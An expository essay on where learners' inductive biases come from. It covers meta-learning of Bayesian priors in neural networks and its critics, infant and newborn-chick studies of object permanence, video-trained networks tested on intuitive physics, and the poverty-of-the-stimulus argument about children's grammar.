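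The similar scores do not show that the two learners had the same prior, because McCoy and Griffiths deliberately chose a different one for the network. When they drew 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4% contained only one string, which would have given the network little to learn from. The Bayesian learner, in turn, performed worse with the new operations in McCoy and Griffiths's prior.

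A better test was to change the prior and see whether the network changed with it. McCoy and Griffiths removed the repetition operation from the prior and reran the meta-learning. The resulting network needed more examples to learn languages that involve repetition, as expected if it had acquired the prior. They also removed an operation that synchronizes distant parts of a string, and the network got worse at languages that need it.

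### The test on English

McCoy and Griffiths next trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had 17,096 different words, so they replaced the network's input and output layers with randomly initialized ones and kept the rest.

They measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if 20 words were equally likely. The meta-learned network reached 19.66 and the standard network 19.75, a difference of less than half a percent. With this much text, the prior made little difference. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) give results for smaller amounts of text in a preprint with the same title. When a small network learned from one thirty-second of the text, meta-learning lowered the perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

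The benefits for grammar were also mixed. The meta-learned network was usually better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which is consistent with the repetition operation in its prior. But on one set of plausible sentences, its overall advantage disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths left out the items that tested nesting. It also predicted more repetition of sentences than the standard network did. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this because the prior included an operation that keeps parts of a string in step, but the effect remained when they removed that operation.

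They conclude that the method reliably transfers the chosen bias within the range of tasks used in meta-learning, but that its effects are harder to predict outside that range. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), a comment on the article, goes further, arguing that the simulations do not support the claim that such networks learn English rapidly. The results on the full text give that criticism some support, but they are less relevant to whether the network acquired a prior over formal languages.

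### Prior-training and pretraining

McCoy and Griffiths call their method "prior-training" and distinguish it from pretraining, which trains a network on a large, general body of data before the task of interest. They describe pretraining as learning and prior-training as learning to learn. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to make good predictions now, while MAML adjusts them to make good predictions after some further training.

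A network with two weights can illustrate the difference. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, so it computes a line with slope ab. The initial weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) both give a slope of 1, so they make identical predictions, and pretraining does not favour either. But they learn at different speeds. If a new task needs a slope of 2, one step of gradient descent on a single example, with a step size of 0.05, raises the first network's slope to 1.10 and the second's to 1.46. MAML can distinguish between them, and would favour the faster one if the slopes varied widely between tasks.

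McCoy and Griffiths also pretrained a network to predict the next symbol in strings pooled from all 25,000 languages, but this helped far less than MAML did. They acknowledge that pretraining affects a network's inductive bias too, but less directly.

The distinction between learning and meta-learning depends on what the training examples contain, as well as on the training method. McCoy and Griffiths class PFNs as learning because they use ordinary training. But each example a PFN receives is a whole data set from a new task, so the network can predict well only by working out the task from the data. Ordinary training can therefore teach a network how to learn new tasks.

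### Useful circuits or a preference for simplicity

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, accept that MAML helps a network learn formal languages, but doubt that it transfers the prior. They think the initial weights store useful circuits, such as one for counting. A network that starts with a counting circuit can learn many languages quickly, whether or not it prefers simple ones.

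They first created 5,000 languages whose definitions ranged evenly from short to long. They then meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. They reasoned that if MAML transferred the distribution of tasks, a network that had learned to prefer complex rules should generalise badly. Both groups did much better than networks without meta-learning, and there was no real difference between the two groups.

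This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Bayesian learner might have passed the same test. If each of ten strings doubled the odds in favour of the right rule, together they would easily outweigh a moderate preference for complex rules. The result is evidence against a strong preference for simplicity, or at least against the need for one, but the test could have missed a weak preference.

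Goodale and colleagues' second experiment is harder to reconcile with a copied prior. The experiment used a single language for all the meta-learning and changed only which symbols stood for which letters. A prior that matched these tasks would give every other kind of language a probability of zero, so a network that had copied it should fail on those languages. Instead, meta-learning on one language that requires counting, such as AⁿBⁿCⁿ (ABC, AABBCC and so on), helped as much as meta-learning on all 5,000 languages. Meta-learning on a language that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as Aⁿ, hardly helped.

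The bias a network acquires from samples of a prior also depends on the type of network. The experiments described above used LSTMs, which can count. Goodale and colleagues also tried GRUs, a similar design that earlier work had found unable to count as LSTMs do, and meta-learning on the same languages gave no benefit. McCoy and Griffiths had also found that their method worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

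Goodale and colleagues inferred the counting circuits from their networks' performance and did not look inside the networks for them. Such circuits would also explain McCoy and Griffiths's best evidence. Removing repetition from the prior also removes the languages from which a network would learn to count, so both accounts predict that the network will do worse.

The two accounts are also closer than the title of Goodale and colleagues' paper suggests. A counter is an inductive bias, so someone who thinks every inductive bias amounts to a prior would say the network has a prior favouring languages that involve counting. Goodale and colleagues accept that MAML may learn *a* prior, but deny that it has to be the one that generated the tasks.

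### One starting point

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that MAML does not produce a prior, because a prior is a distribution over hypotheses and a set of initial weights is only one hypothesis. They also hold that a prior normally enters the objective, the quantity that learning optimises. McCoy and Griffiths's network learns each new language by minimising an ordinary loss, with no term for the prior.

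A rule that the prior must be in the objective would exclude PFNs, the clearest case of networks that follow a prior. A PFN's loss contains no term for the prior, but the PFN reproduces full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all hypotheses. A learner with the prior in its objective, as in weight decay, finds only the single most probable hypothesis. In the earlier example of a unit with two inputs, that hypothesis gives an output of 1 for the input (1, 1) with certainty, while the average gives that output a probability of only 3/4.

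(The Bayesian side of McCoy and Griffiths's comparison did not average either. For each language, they used the rule with the highest posterior probability among four candidates that Yang and Piantadosi had listed.)

The objection about a single starting point is stronger, because a starting point records the centre of the prior but not its width. Suppose each task is to find one number, and the answers are 1 for half the tasks and 5 for the rest. MAML would choose 3 as the starting point, as it would if the answers were 2.9 and 3.1. After one measurement with a variance of 1, a Bayesian learner with a normal prior of matching mean and variance would move 80% of the way to the measurement in the first case and only 1% in the second.

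In a network with more than one layer, however, the initial weights can carry more information than a single hypothesis. The weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) compute the same line, but training changes its slope much more readily from one starting point than from the other, which resembles the difference between a narrow prior and a wide one. Initial weights can thus carry some information about width, but only in combination with a training procedure.

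*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) made this combination precise, and McCoy and Griffiths cite its result in support of using MAML. The paper starts from the idea that early stopping acts like a normal prior centred on the initial weights, a match that is exact for linear regression with squared error. MAML then estimates the centre of that prior from many tasks, much as the marble model learned about bags in general.

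Grant and colleagues caution that in a non-linear network, a few steps of gradient descent give the peak of some implicit posterior, which may not be one that anybody has written down. The method also replaces the average over possible weights with a single estimate for each task. They suggest improving it with an approximation that accounts for uncertainty around the estimate. Rochussen and Fortuin go further and learn a distribution over a network's weights, with a mean and a variance that anyone can inspect.

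Well and colleagues give three reasons why Grant and colleagues' result does not support McCoy and Griffiths' argument. First, the LSTM is not a linear regression, so the exact result does not apply. Second, even if it did, nothing guarantees that the implied prior would match the prior over languages. Both points seem right. Third, they argue that training for a fixed number of steps cannot balance fitting the data against staying near the starting point. This is wrong for the linear case, where it does exactly that. They fairly add that MAML does not determine how many steps would give the right balance.

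### What happens with longer training and longer strings

McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. Well and colleagues continued training one of their published networks for 55 passes, with 10 or 100 strings from each of the 56 languages. The loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where the test contained few strings from the training set. By contrast, more computing time only brings a Bayesian learner closer to the correct posterior.

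On Grant and colleagues' reading, generalisation should deteriorate somewhat with longer training, because the weights move further from their starting point, which weakens the implied prior, and MAML had tuned the initial weights for training on only 1 to 20 small batches of strings. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that the whole procedure acts like a prior, but not with the claim that the prior is in the initial weights, since the same weights lead to good or bad generalisation depending on when training stops.

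Well and colleagues also criticise the score based on the 25 most probable strings. In the language AⁿBⁿ, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, and longer strings are rarer. A network can get a perfect score by learning the common strings without learning the rule. Well and colleagues therefore checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right place for every n up to 1,000.

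| Training strings | Longest n in training | Score on the 25 most probable strings | Largest n with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it is right for every n. An LSTM can represent this rule too, but the network predicted the end of longer strings too early, and the error grew with n.

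These failures affect very few strings. In the distribution that Well and colleagues used, only about one string in five million has an n above 38. But the network also did worse than the correct rule on ordinary strings. After 1,000 training strings, its average loss per symbol was 0.306, compared with 0.273 for the rule, and the rarest strings contribute too little to the average to explain the gap.

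The first row of the table supports Goodale and colleagues' account. After training on ten strings, none with more than four A's, the network correctly ended strings with as many as 51 A's. It could not have memorised those endings, so it probably started with something like a counter. But the counter was still inexact after 100,000 strings. A learner with a strong preference for short rules would have adopted the rule "as many B's as A's" much sooner. The network acquired a bias that helps with such languages, but not the prior from which McCoy and Griffiths drew the languages.

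Some purposes may not require an exact copy of the prior. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used distillation to get networks to learn new concepts from a few examples, as people do. Lake (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, started with a network trained to imitate a Bayesian model, then deliberately moved it away from that model by training it further on human behaviour. This training continued until the network stopped getting better at predicting behaviour it had not been trained on.

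## What infants and animals know about objects before they learn

Researchers can find out what bias a network picked up from its training by training another network on different tasks, as McCoy and Griffiths did when they removed repetition from the training tasks. Psychologists can't do this with babies, so they must infer what babies start with from their behavior in the first months, or from newborn animals whose entire visual experience a laboratory can control.

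Whether knowledge about objects is innate is a separate question from whether contrary data can change it, as data can change a prior distribution wherever it is above zero. Learned knowledge can be hard to change. For example, a chick learns which object to follow (normally the hen) soon after hatching and is then slow to switch. An innate expectation could be so weak that a week of experience would overturn it.

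### Two views of what is innate

Elizabeth Spelke, whose core knowledge systems Chollet used as the basis for ARC, makes the nativist case in *What Babies Know* (2022). Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) lists six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness. The object system represents things as solid bodies that continue to exist when out of sight and move along connected paths. Spelke argues that children learn so fast because they start with these systems, and that animals as distantly related to us as birds and fish may share them.

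The object system has surprising gaps. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen was removed, the infants looked at one object for no longer than at two, even though other measures showed that they noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe. With two screens and a visible space between them, infants did look longer at a single object. Spelke concludes that infants keep track of objects by where they are and how they move, rather than by their form or function. Ten-month-olds have presumably never seen a duck turn into a shoe, so it isn't obvious how ordinary experience would produce this gap.

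The best-known case for learning is *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues. They accept that something is innate and distinguish three forms it could take. Innate representations are specific pieces of knowledge, as if a designer had set a network's individual weights in advance. Innate architecture is the types of neuron, the number of layers and the connections between regions. Convolution, which Marcus calls innate, is architecture in this sense. Innate timing is when each part of the brain matures and starts to receive input. Elman and colleagues doubt that genes specify much detailed knowledge in the cortex. They think architecture and timing can lead nearly all infants to the same knowledge, because all infants grow up among solid objects. Object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, could then be early and universal without being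 an innate representation.

### Longer looking at impossible events

Young infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a typical experiment, researchers repeat one event until the infant loses interest (habituation), then show two new events. If the infant looks longer at one, this suggests that the infant finds it more novel or surprising than the other.

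Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method in 1983 to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single thing. The infants watched a rod whose middle was behind a block. The researchers then took the block away and showed either one complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. If the infants had seen a complete rod before, the two short rods should look new. When the rod had stood still, infants looked equally long at both displays. When its visible ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had taken the moving rod to be whole.

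In a later experiment, the infants sat in a moving chair. They treated the rod as whole if it moved, even when its image stayed at the same place in their field of view, but not if only they moved. They were therefore responding to the rod's movement in space, not just to movement across the eye. The results with stationary rods also surprised Spelke, because adults readily see such a rod as complete.

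Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested object permanence in 1985 with infants about five months old. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The researchers then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it, after about 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the impossible event. When there was no box in the way, they did not look longer at the full swing.

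### What looking time measures

Critics object that infants may look longer for reasons unrelated to physics. An impossible event usually looks different from a possible one, and infants attend to changes in colour, brightness and motion. The drawbridge experiment partly controls for this, because the impossible event repeated the full swing the infants already knew, while the possible event contained a new movement. But infants who have not quite lost interest in something sometimes prefer it to something new, which would also make them look longer at the full swing. The condition without a box in the way is evidence against this explanation, though one small experiment cannot rule it out.

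Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the objection on data from 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They compared how long infants in each study looked at the last familiar event, the first new but expected event, and the first unexpected event. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the familiar one, a difference that measures their response to visual novelty. They looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, a difference that measures surprise.

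Kunin and colleagues found that different factors affect infants' responses to surprise and to visual novelty, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to novelty. The response to novelty was larger in studies that continued the familiar event until infants lost interest than in studies that showed it a fixed number of times, but the response to surprise did not depend on this. That makes it harder to explain surprise by a lingering preference for the familiar, which should have mattered more when infants had not fully lost interest. The response to surprise was also smaller in studies of older infants, while the response to novelty did not vary with age.

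The analysis is good evidence that infants respond to more than visual change. But the effect is small (0.29 standard deviations), and one of two checks for publication bias suggested that imprecise studies with weak results were missing. Many of the studies were about agents and their goals, and the analysis includes neither of the two classic experiments on objects.

At least one prominent finding about infants has failed to replicate, though it concerned a social question. Earlier work had reported that infants prefer a character who helps another to one who gets in its way. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* tested this with 567 infants from 37 laboratories, and 49% of those in the social condition chose the helper. This result does not contradict the studies of objects, but it is a reason to want equally large tests of them.

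Even a reliable surprise response at five months would not settle whether knowledge about objects is innate, because by then an infant has spent hundreds of hours watching things disappear and come back. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can see and walk soon after birth, notes that the infant findings fit early learning as well as unlearned knowledge. According to Spelke, some newborns have passed a version of the rod test, but only when the rod jumped rapidly between positions.

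### Chicks raised in impossible worlds

Newly hatched chicks can walk, and they try to stay close to the first conspicuous object they see. A researcher can therefore control everything a chick has ever seen and then observe where it searches for a hidden object. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. The screens displayed a virtual room, and a computer ran the experiment day and night.

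In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object that moved around the room and never went behind anything. In the tests, two virtual barriers rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct barrier. Seven of the eight also succeeded in a harder version, in which a barrier slid in front of the object and then carried it, still hidden, back to the side. Before the tests, the chicks had never seen one object pass behind another, so they could not have learned from examples that hidden objects stay where they are.

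The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind a barrier was still there when the barriers came down. Another four grew up in a world where the object always turned up behind the other barrier, although it had not crossed the gap between them. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the object's position was equally predictable in both worlds. In the tests, the barriers stayed up, and all eight chicks spent more time near the barrier where the object had disappeared, including the four that had never seen it reappear there.

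After thousands of such events, a Bayesian learner would have switched to the rule "it will be behind the other barrier", even if it had started with odds of a million to one against that rule. The chicks behaved as if the rule had a prior probability of zero.

Wood and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that learning about objects may be confined to a critical period, an early stage of development after which experience has little effect. They think waves of activity in the retina before hatching could train the brain during this period, because the waves are connected patches that move along continuous paths. In that case, the chick's starting point need not exclude the strange rule, but its learning procedure no longer responds to the evidence. It would also be harder to separate innate from learned knowledge, since the brain would be learning from data it generated itself.

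A chick might also pass the second experiment's test by going to the last place where it saw the object, whatever it expected to find. That habit would not explain the results of the harder trials in the first experiment, where the chicks last saw the object in the middle of the room, but Wood and colleagues did not use those trials with the chicks from the impossible world. The result needs repeating because there were only four chicks in each world, though the automated tests averaged 1,661 trials per chick, enough to make each animal's behaviour clear.

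Experience can still disrupt the constraint. Earlier experiments had shown that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place develop impaired object permanence. The chicks in the first experiment had watched an object move smoothly for four days before their tests. Their success therefore shows that they did not need to see objects hidden and revealed, but it does not show that they could have succeeded without any visual experience. Wood and colleagues' conclusion that object permanence "develops prenatally" goes somewhat further than this evidence supports.

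Other knowledge about objects requires experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognise virtual objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the birds' abilities, two-day-old chicks pass some tests with fully hidden objects and fail others. In particular, chicks have trouble predicting where a ball will stop from the direction it was moving.

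Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had found a similar resistance to experience in cats, in experiments on depth that Spelke describes. They raised cats in the dark and then put them on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. Strong glass covered both sides, so the cats could safely walk on either. At first they used both, but after a few days in the light they began to avoid the deep side, even though they had only ever found it safe. This preference developed after birth, so a preference can resist data without being present at birth.

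### The assumption that light comes from above

A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump. The same disc upside down looks like a dent. A dent lit from below would look the same as a bump lit from above, so the picture alone does not determine the shape. People see the first disc as a bump because they assume that light comes from above.

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, found that people revise the assumption that light comes from above when they interact with objects that contradict it. The change also affected a task the participants had not trained on. A follow-up, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010), explicitly treats the assumption as a prior distribution over the direction of the light.

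The distribution is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, with a centre μ and a concentration κ, which is larger when the curve is narrower. A disc whose bright edge faces the direction θ is a bump if the light comes from θ, and a dent if it comes from the opposite side. If bumps and dents are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a bump = exp(2κ cos(θ − μ)).

Suppose κ is 1 and μ is straight up. A disc that is bright at the top then has an 88% probability of being a bump, and one with its bright edge 100 degrees to the right has a 41% probability. If training moves μ 30 degrees to the right, the second disc's probability rises to 66%, so it now looks more like a bump than a dent. The model assumes that people answer "bump" with this probability instead of always choosing the likelier shape, and it fitted the participants' answers well.

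To move μ, Adams and colleagues let people touch the virtual objects through a device that pushed back against a finger. The objects' shapes matched a light source 30 degrees to one side of the direction each person had assumed at the start, so some objects that looked like dents felt like bumps. In tests without touch, participants' light priors shifted significantly towards the new direction during the first three-hour session, and they shifted further the next day.

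This is what one would expect of a prior distribution that gives some probability to every direction, but people did not revise it according to Bayes' rule. A second group could touch the objects and also see their depth with both eyes from the start of each training trial. They had better evidence about the light than the first group, yet they learned much less. Adams and colleagues think that learning depends on an "oops" factor. The first group, who had touch but could not see the depth, initially saw the wrong shape and had to correct it, while the second group never made the mistake. A third group, who saw the depth only after a delay, learned as much as the first.

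The change also lasted too long for a single, constantly updated prior to explain. Participants who came back over the following week still had shifted priors in the laboratory, despite days of ordinary light from overhead. Adams and colleagues suggest that they had learned a separate prior for the laboratory. A hierarchical model could represent this by treating the laboratory and the outside world like two of Kemp and colleagues' bags of marbles.

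A few hours of training shifted an assumption about light that adults had held for decades, whereas thousands of events over four days left the chicks' behaviour unchanged. If the chicks expected the object to be where it had disappeared, those events repeatedly contradicted their expectation. The comparison is suggestive, but the two experiments differ in species and age as well as in the kind of knowledge. The adults also had to judge each shape before learning that they were wrong, while the chicks could simply watch. Given these differences, it would be rash to conclude that knowledge of objects is always a hard constraint and knowledge of light always a revisable distribution. The ease of changing the light prior also doesn't show that it was learned.

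### Networks trained on video

Some nativists argue that children's experience is too noisy or limited to teach them what they know about objects. A network that learned the same things from video would weaken that argument. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting missing parts of a video. It predicts an internal representation of those parts rather than their pixels, and it is given no definition of an object.

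The tests copy the method used with infants. The network receives a pair of videos. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both, but comes out again in only one. Prediction error serves as a measure of surprise, and the network passes if its error is larger for the impossible video. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance on IntPhys. A version trained on only 128 unique hours of tutorial video, repeated many times, still scored above 70%.

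Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this better for permanence and continuity, on which V-JEPA did well, than for solidity and collisions, on which it did no better than untrained networks. Solidity and collisions are part of what Spelke attributes to infants. The researchers also chose the video length that gave each network its best score on each property, so the scores are best cases.

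In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam rather than tutorial videos. SAYCam is a set of recordings from cameras worn by three children between 6 and 32 months old. They tested the model on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, and compared it with other networks.

| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
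|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, a later version | About 1.7 million hours, mostly from other people's viewpoints | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored above 70% on the original IntPhys, so much of its success did not carry over to more realistic scenes. Su and colleagues suggest that visual data alone may not be enough and that children may also learn from their own movements. Their experiment cannot show whether a child's view is better or worse than other video, because every network scored close to chance. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found somewhat more information inside such networks by using probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity. The probes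 scored roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2.

A high score on the easier benchmark may not reflect object permanence either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, hid part of a scene from V-JEPA 2 just as a moving ball entered it. They compared the network's prediction for the hidden part with its representations of two scenes, one with the ball and one without. At first, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. For a ball that had stopped, the figure averaged 41%. Yet this network scored 84% on IntPhys. It did better when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding scene, as in its original training. Even then, it kept track of a moving ball for only about a second, whereas Wood's chicks remembered where an object was for at least a minute.

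Xie and Alanwar trained the network's predictor for only 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of cases in which it predicted that the ball was still in the box rose from 5% to 100%. They call what the network learned a "prior", in the broad sense. Its score on the IntPhys benchmark also rose, to 93%, but it rose just as much after training on scenes without containers, so the benchmark was a poor guide to whether the network predicted that hidden objects persist.

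In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had more success with children's recordings, using 868 hours of video from 34 children, or roughly three months of waking life. Their network receives one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the visible pieces of the second are mainly useful for working out what has moved.

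The trained network was tested without any further examples. It identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy. On a test of a hand moving one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in most categories, such as whether an object moves when its support does. V-JEPA 2 did equally well after its usual training but not when trained on the children's recordings. When the new network was trained on only 132 hours of recordings from one child, it did about as well on most tasks as when it was trained on recordings from all 34 children.

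The physics test is fairly lenient. It shows the network where the hand ends up, and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame is. It also does not test object permanence, because the network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them. The results are therefore better evidence about what happens when things touch and move than about the knowledge Baillargeon and Wood tested.

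Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", which is close to Elman's. The network's structure, its training task and the procedures for questioning it are built in, while its knowledge of scenes comes from video. The network did much worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames during training, so the built-in part matters. One of the procedures also contains an assumption about objects. To find an object's outline, it shifts a small patch of the image, uses the network to predict what else will move, and counts everything that moves with the patch as part of the same object. Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds seemed to use much the same rule when they treated the two ends of a moving rod as one object. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied such procedures, so even their case for learning allows for some innate knowledge of what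 an object is.

If a network succeeds in this way, the knowledge can be learned from that video with that architecture and training. This is a real problem for the claim that children's visual experience contains too little information. It does not show that infants learn the same way, or that they need to learn it at all. The children in these recordings were about five months or older, while Kellman and Spelke's infants were four months old. The network also saw many objects pass behind others, while the chicks in Wood's first experiment never saw this. A closer comparison would train a network only on what those chicks saw, a single object moving around an empty room, and test where it predicts the object will be after a barrier hides it.

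## What children bring to learning a language

Children learn whichever language they grow up with, so no particular language can be innate. But many linguists think children are born knowing something about what human languages are like, because the speech they hear contains too little information to account for what they come to know. Noam Chomsky has made this argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, since the 1960s. Linguists usually illustrate it with the way English speakers form yes-no questions.

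### The argument from yes-no questions

To turn "The boy is smiling" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb (here "is", in other sentences "was" or "can") to the front. A child who hears many such questions could explain them with a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the statement or with one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules produce different questions from "The boy who is smiling is happy", which has two auxiliaries. Moving the first gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A speaker could apply the first-auxiliary rule just by going through the words in order. The main-clause rule is hierarchical, meaning it depends on how words group into phrases, so the speaker has to treat "the boy who is smiling" as a unit and skip the "is" inside it.

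Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, break the argument into steps. Children aged three to five form complex questions correctly, so they must have grasped the main-clause rule. Nearly all the questions they hear are simple and fit both rules. Children must therefore have some more abstract knowledge that leads them to the main-clause rule, for instance that grammatical rules apply to phrases. The conclusion that this knowledge is innate requires the further premise that children could not have learned it early enough.

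Perfors and colleagues explain that most of these steps have critics. Ambridge and colleagues found in 2008 that six- and seven-year-olds occasionally ask questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" Reali and Christiansen reported in 2005 that a program tracking only pairs and triples of neighbouring words could distinguish correct complex questions from incorrect ones 96% of the time, so a child might get them right without any rule. Children also hear a few complex questions. Legate and Yang estimated that these made up about five to seven of every 10,000 sentences in recordings of two children's conversations, although Chomsky had suggested in 1971 that a person might "go through life without having heard any of the relevant examples".

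### A restriction or a preference

Whether a few examples are enough depends on the learner's prior. "Is the boy smiling?" has the same likelihood under both rules, so a Bayesian learner who hears only simple questions like this will always favour whichever rule had the higher prior probability, no matter how many questions it hears.

Complex questions do change the odds. Suppose a learner starts by favouring the first-auxiliary rule by 1,000 to one, and assumes that speakers break their own rule one time in a hundred. Each question like "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" is then 99 times as probable under the main-clause rule. Two such questions would make the main-clause rule nearly ten times as probable as the first-auxiliary rule.

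That calculation assumes that the learner can consider both rules. Chomsky proposed in 1980 that children cannot, because the mind's notation for linguistic rules "does not permit the formulation of the property leftmost". This would put the first-auxiliary rule outside the child's hypothesis space. But later in the same passage, which Perfors and colleagues quote, Chomsky writes that "leftmost" should be "less accessible" than properties that depend on phrases, which amounts to giving the rule a low prior weight rather than excluding it.

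A child learning English would end up with the same rule whether they started with the restriction or the preference. If the child instead grew up with a language that used the first-auxiliary rule, the restriction would make that rule impossible to learn, while the preference would mean the child needed more examples to learn it.

### A learner that came to prefer phrases

Perfors and colleagues tested whether an ideal Bayesian learner that starts with no preference for phrases would develop that preference from ordinary speech. They used what adults said to a boy, Adam, when he was between two and five years old. After they removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types, 21,671 remained. They then replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 different sentence patterns.

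The learner compared hierarchical grammars, in which a phrase can appear as a unit in different places, with three kinds of linear grammar: a list of all the patterns, a grammar that lets any word follow any other, and a regular grammar, which builds each sentence from one end to the other. All four kinds had the same prior probability, and within each kind simpler grammars had higher priors. The table shows the best hand-written grammar of each kind. The scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

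| Grammar | Rules | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |
| Regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Any word after any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| List of patterns | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |

The regular grammar fits the sentences better than the hierarchical one by 415 in natural log probability, but the hierarchical grammar is simpler, which gives it an advantage of 516. The difference of 101 makes the hierarchical grammar more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular one. When a computer search improved the grammars, the difference grew to 311. A hierarchical grammar was also the most probable given only the first hour of recordings, from when Adam was two years and three months old.

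The winning grammar accepted "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?", although the data contained no such complex questions. It could do this because other sentences in the data showed that "eagles that are alive" can go wherever "eagles" can. The regular grammars accepted neither question. Evidence for phrases is therefore spread throughout the language, even if evidence about complex questions is rare. This weakens the claim that children could not have learned that grammar depends on phrases.

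The learner still had a good deal built in. It could represent hierarchical grammars from the start, and Perfors and colleagues accept that no learner can acquire a structure it cannot represent. The researchers also gave it every word's part of speech. Its prior favored simpler grammars, and this decided the outcome in favor of a hierarchical grammar, because the regular grammar fitted the data better. The researchers supplied the candidate grammars too, either writing them by hand or starting a computer search from ones they had written. A child would have to search an enormous space of possible grammars.

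The scores above also assume that each sentence pattern counts once, however often adults used it. When Perfors and colleagues counted every sentence, a regular grammar scored better by about 10,000. They then tried a model in which speakers sometimes repeat whole sentences from memory, and the hierarchical grammar again scored better, by 299. Their search for the best version of this model was only approximate, so this result is less secure than the others.

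The grammars also specify only which sentences are well formed and do not connect a question with the matching statement, so the learner never acquired the main-clause rule itself. Perfors and colleagues present their work as an account of how a child could learn that language has phrases, which any such rule would require.

### Three claims in one argument

People often use the poverty of the stimulus to support three claims at once: that children need some inductive bias, that this bias is specific to language, and that it is innate. Chomsky holds all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, he thinks adults' mastery of language requires "innate language-specific faculties, constraints, and/or knowledge".

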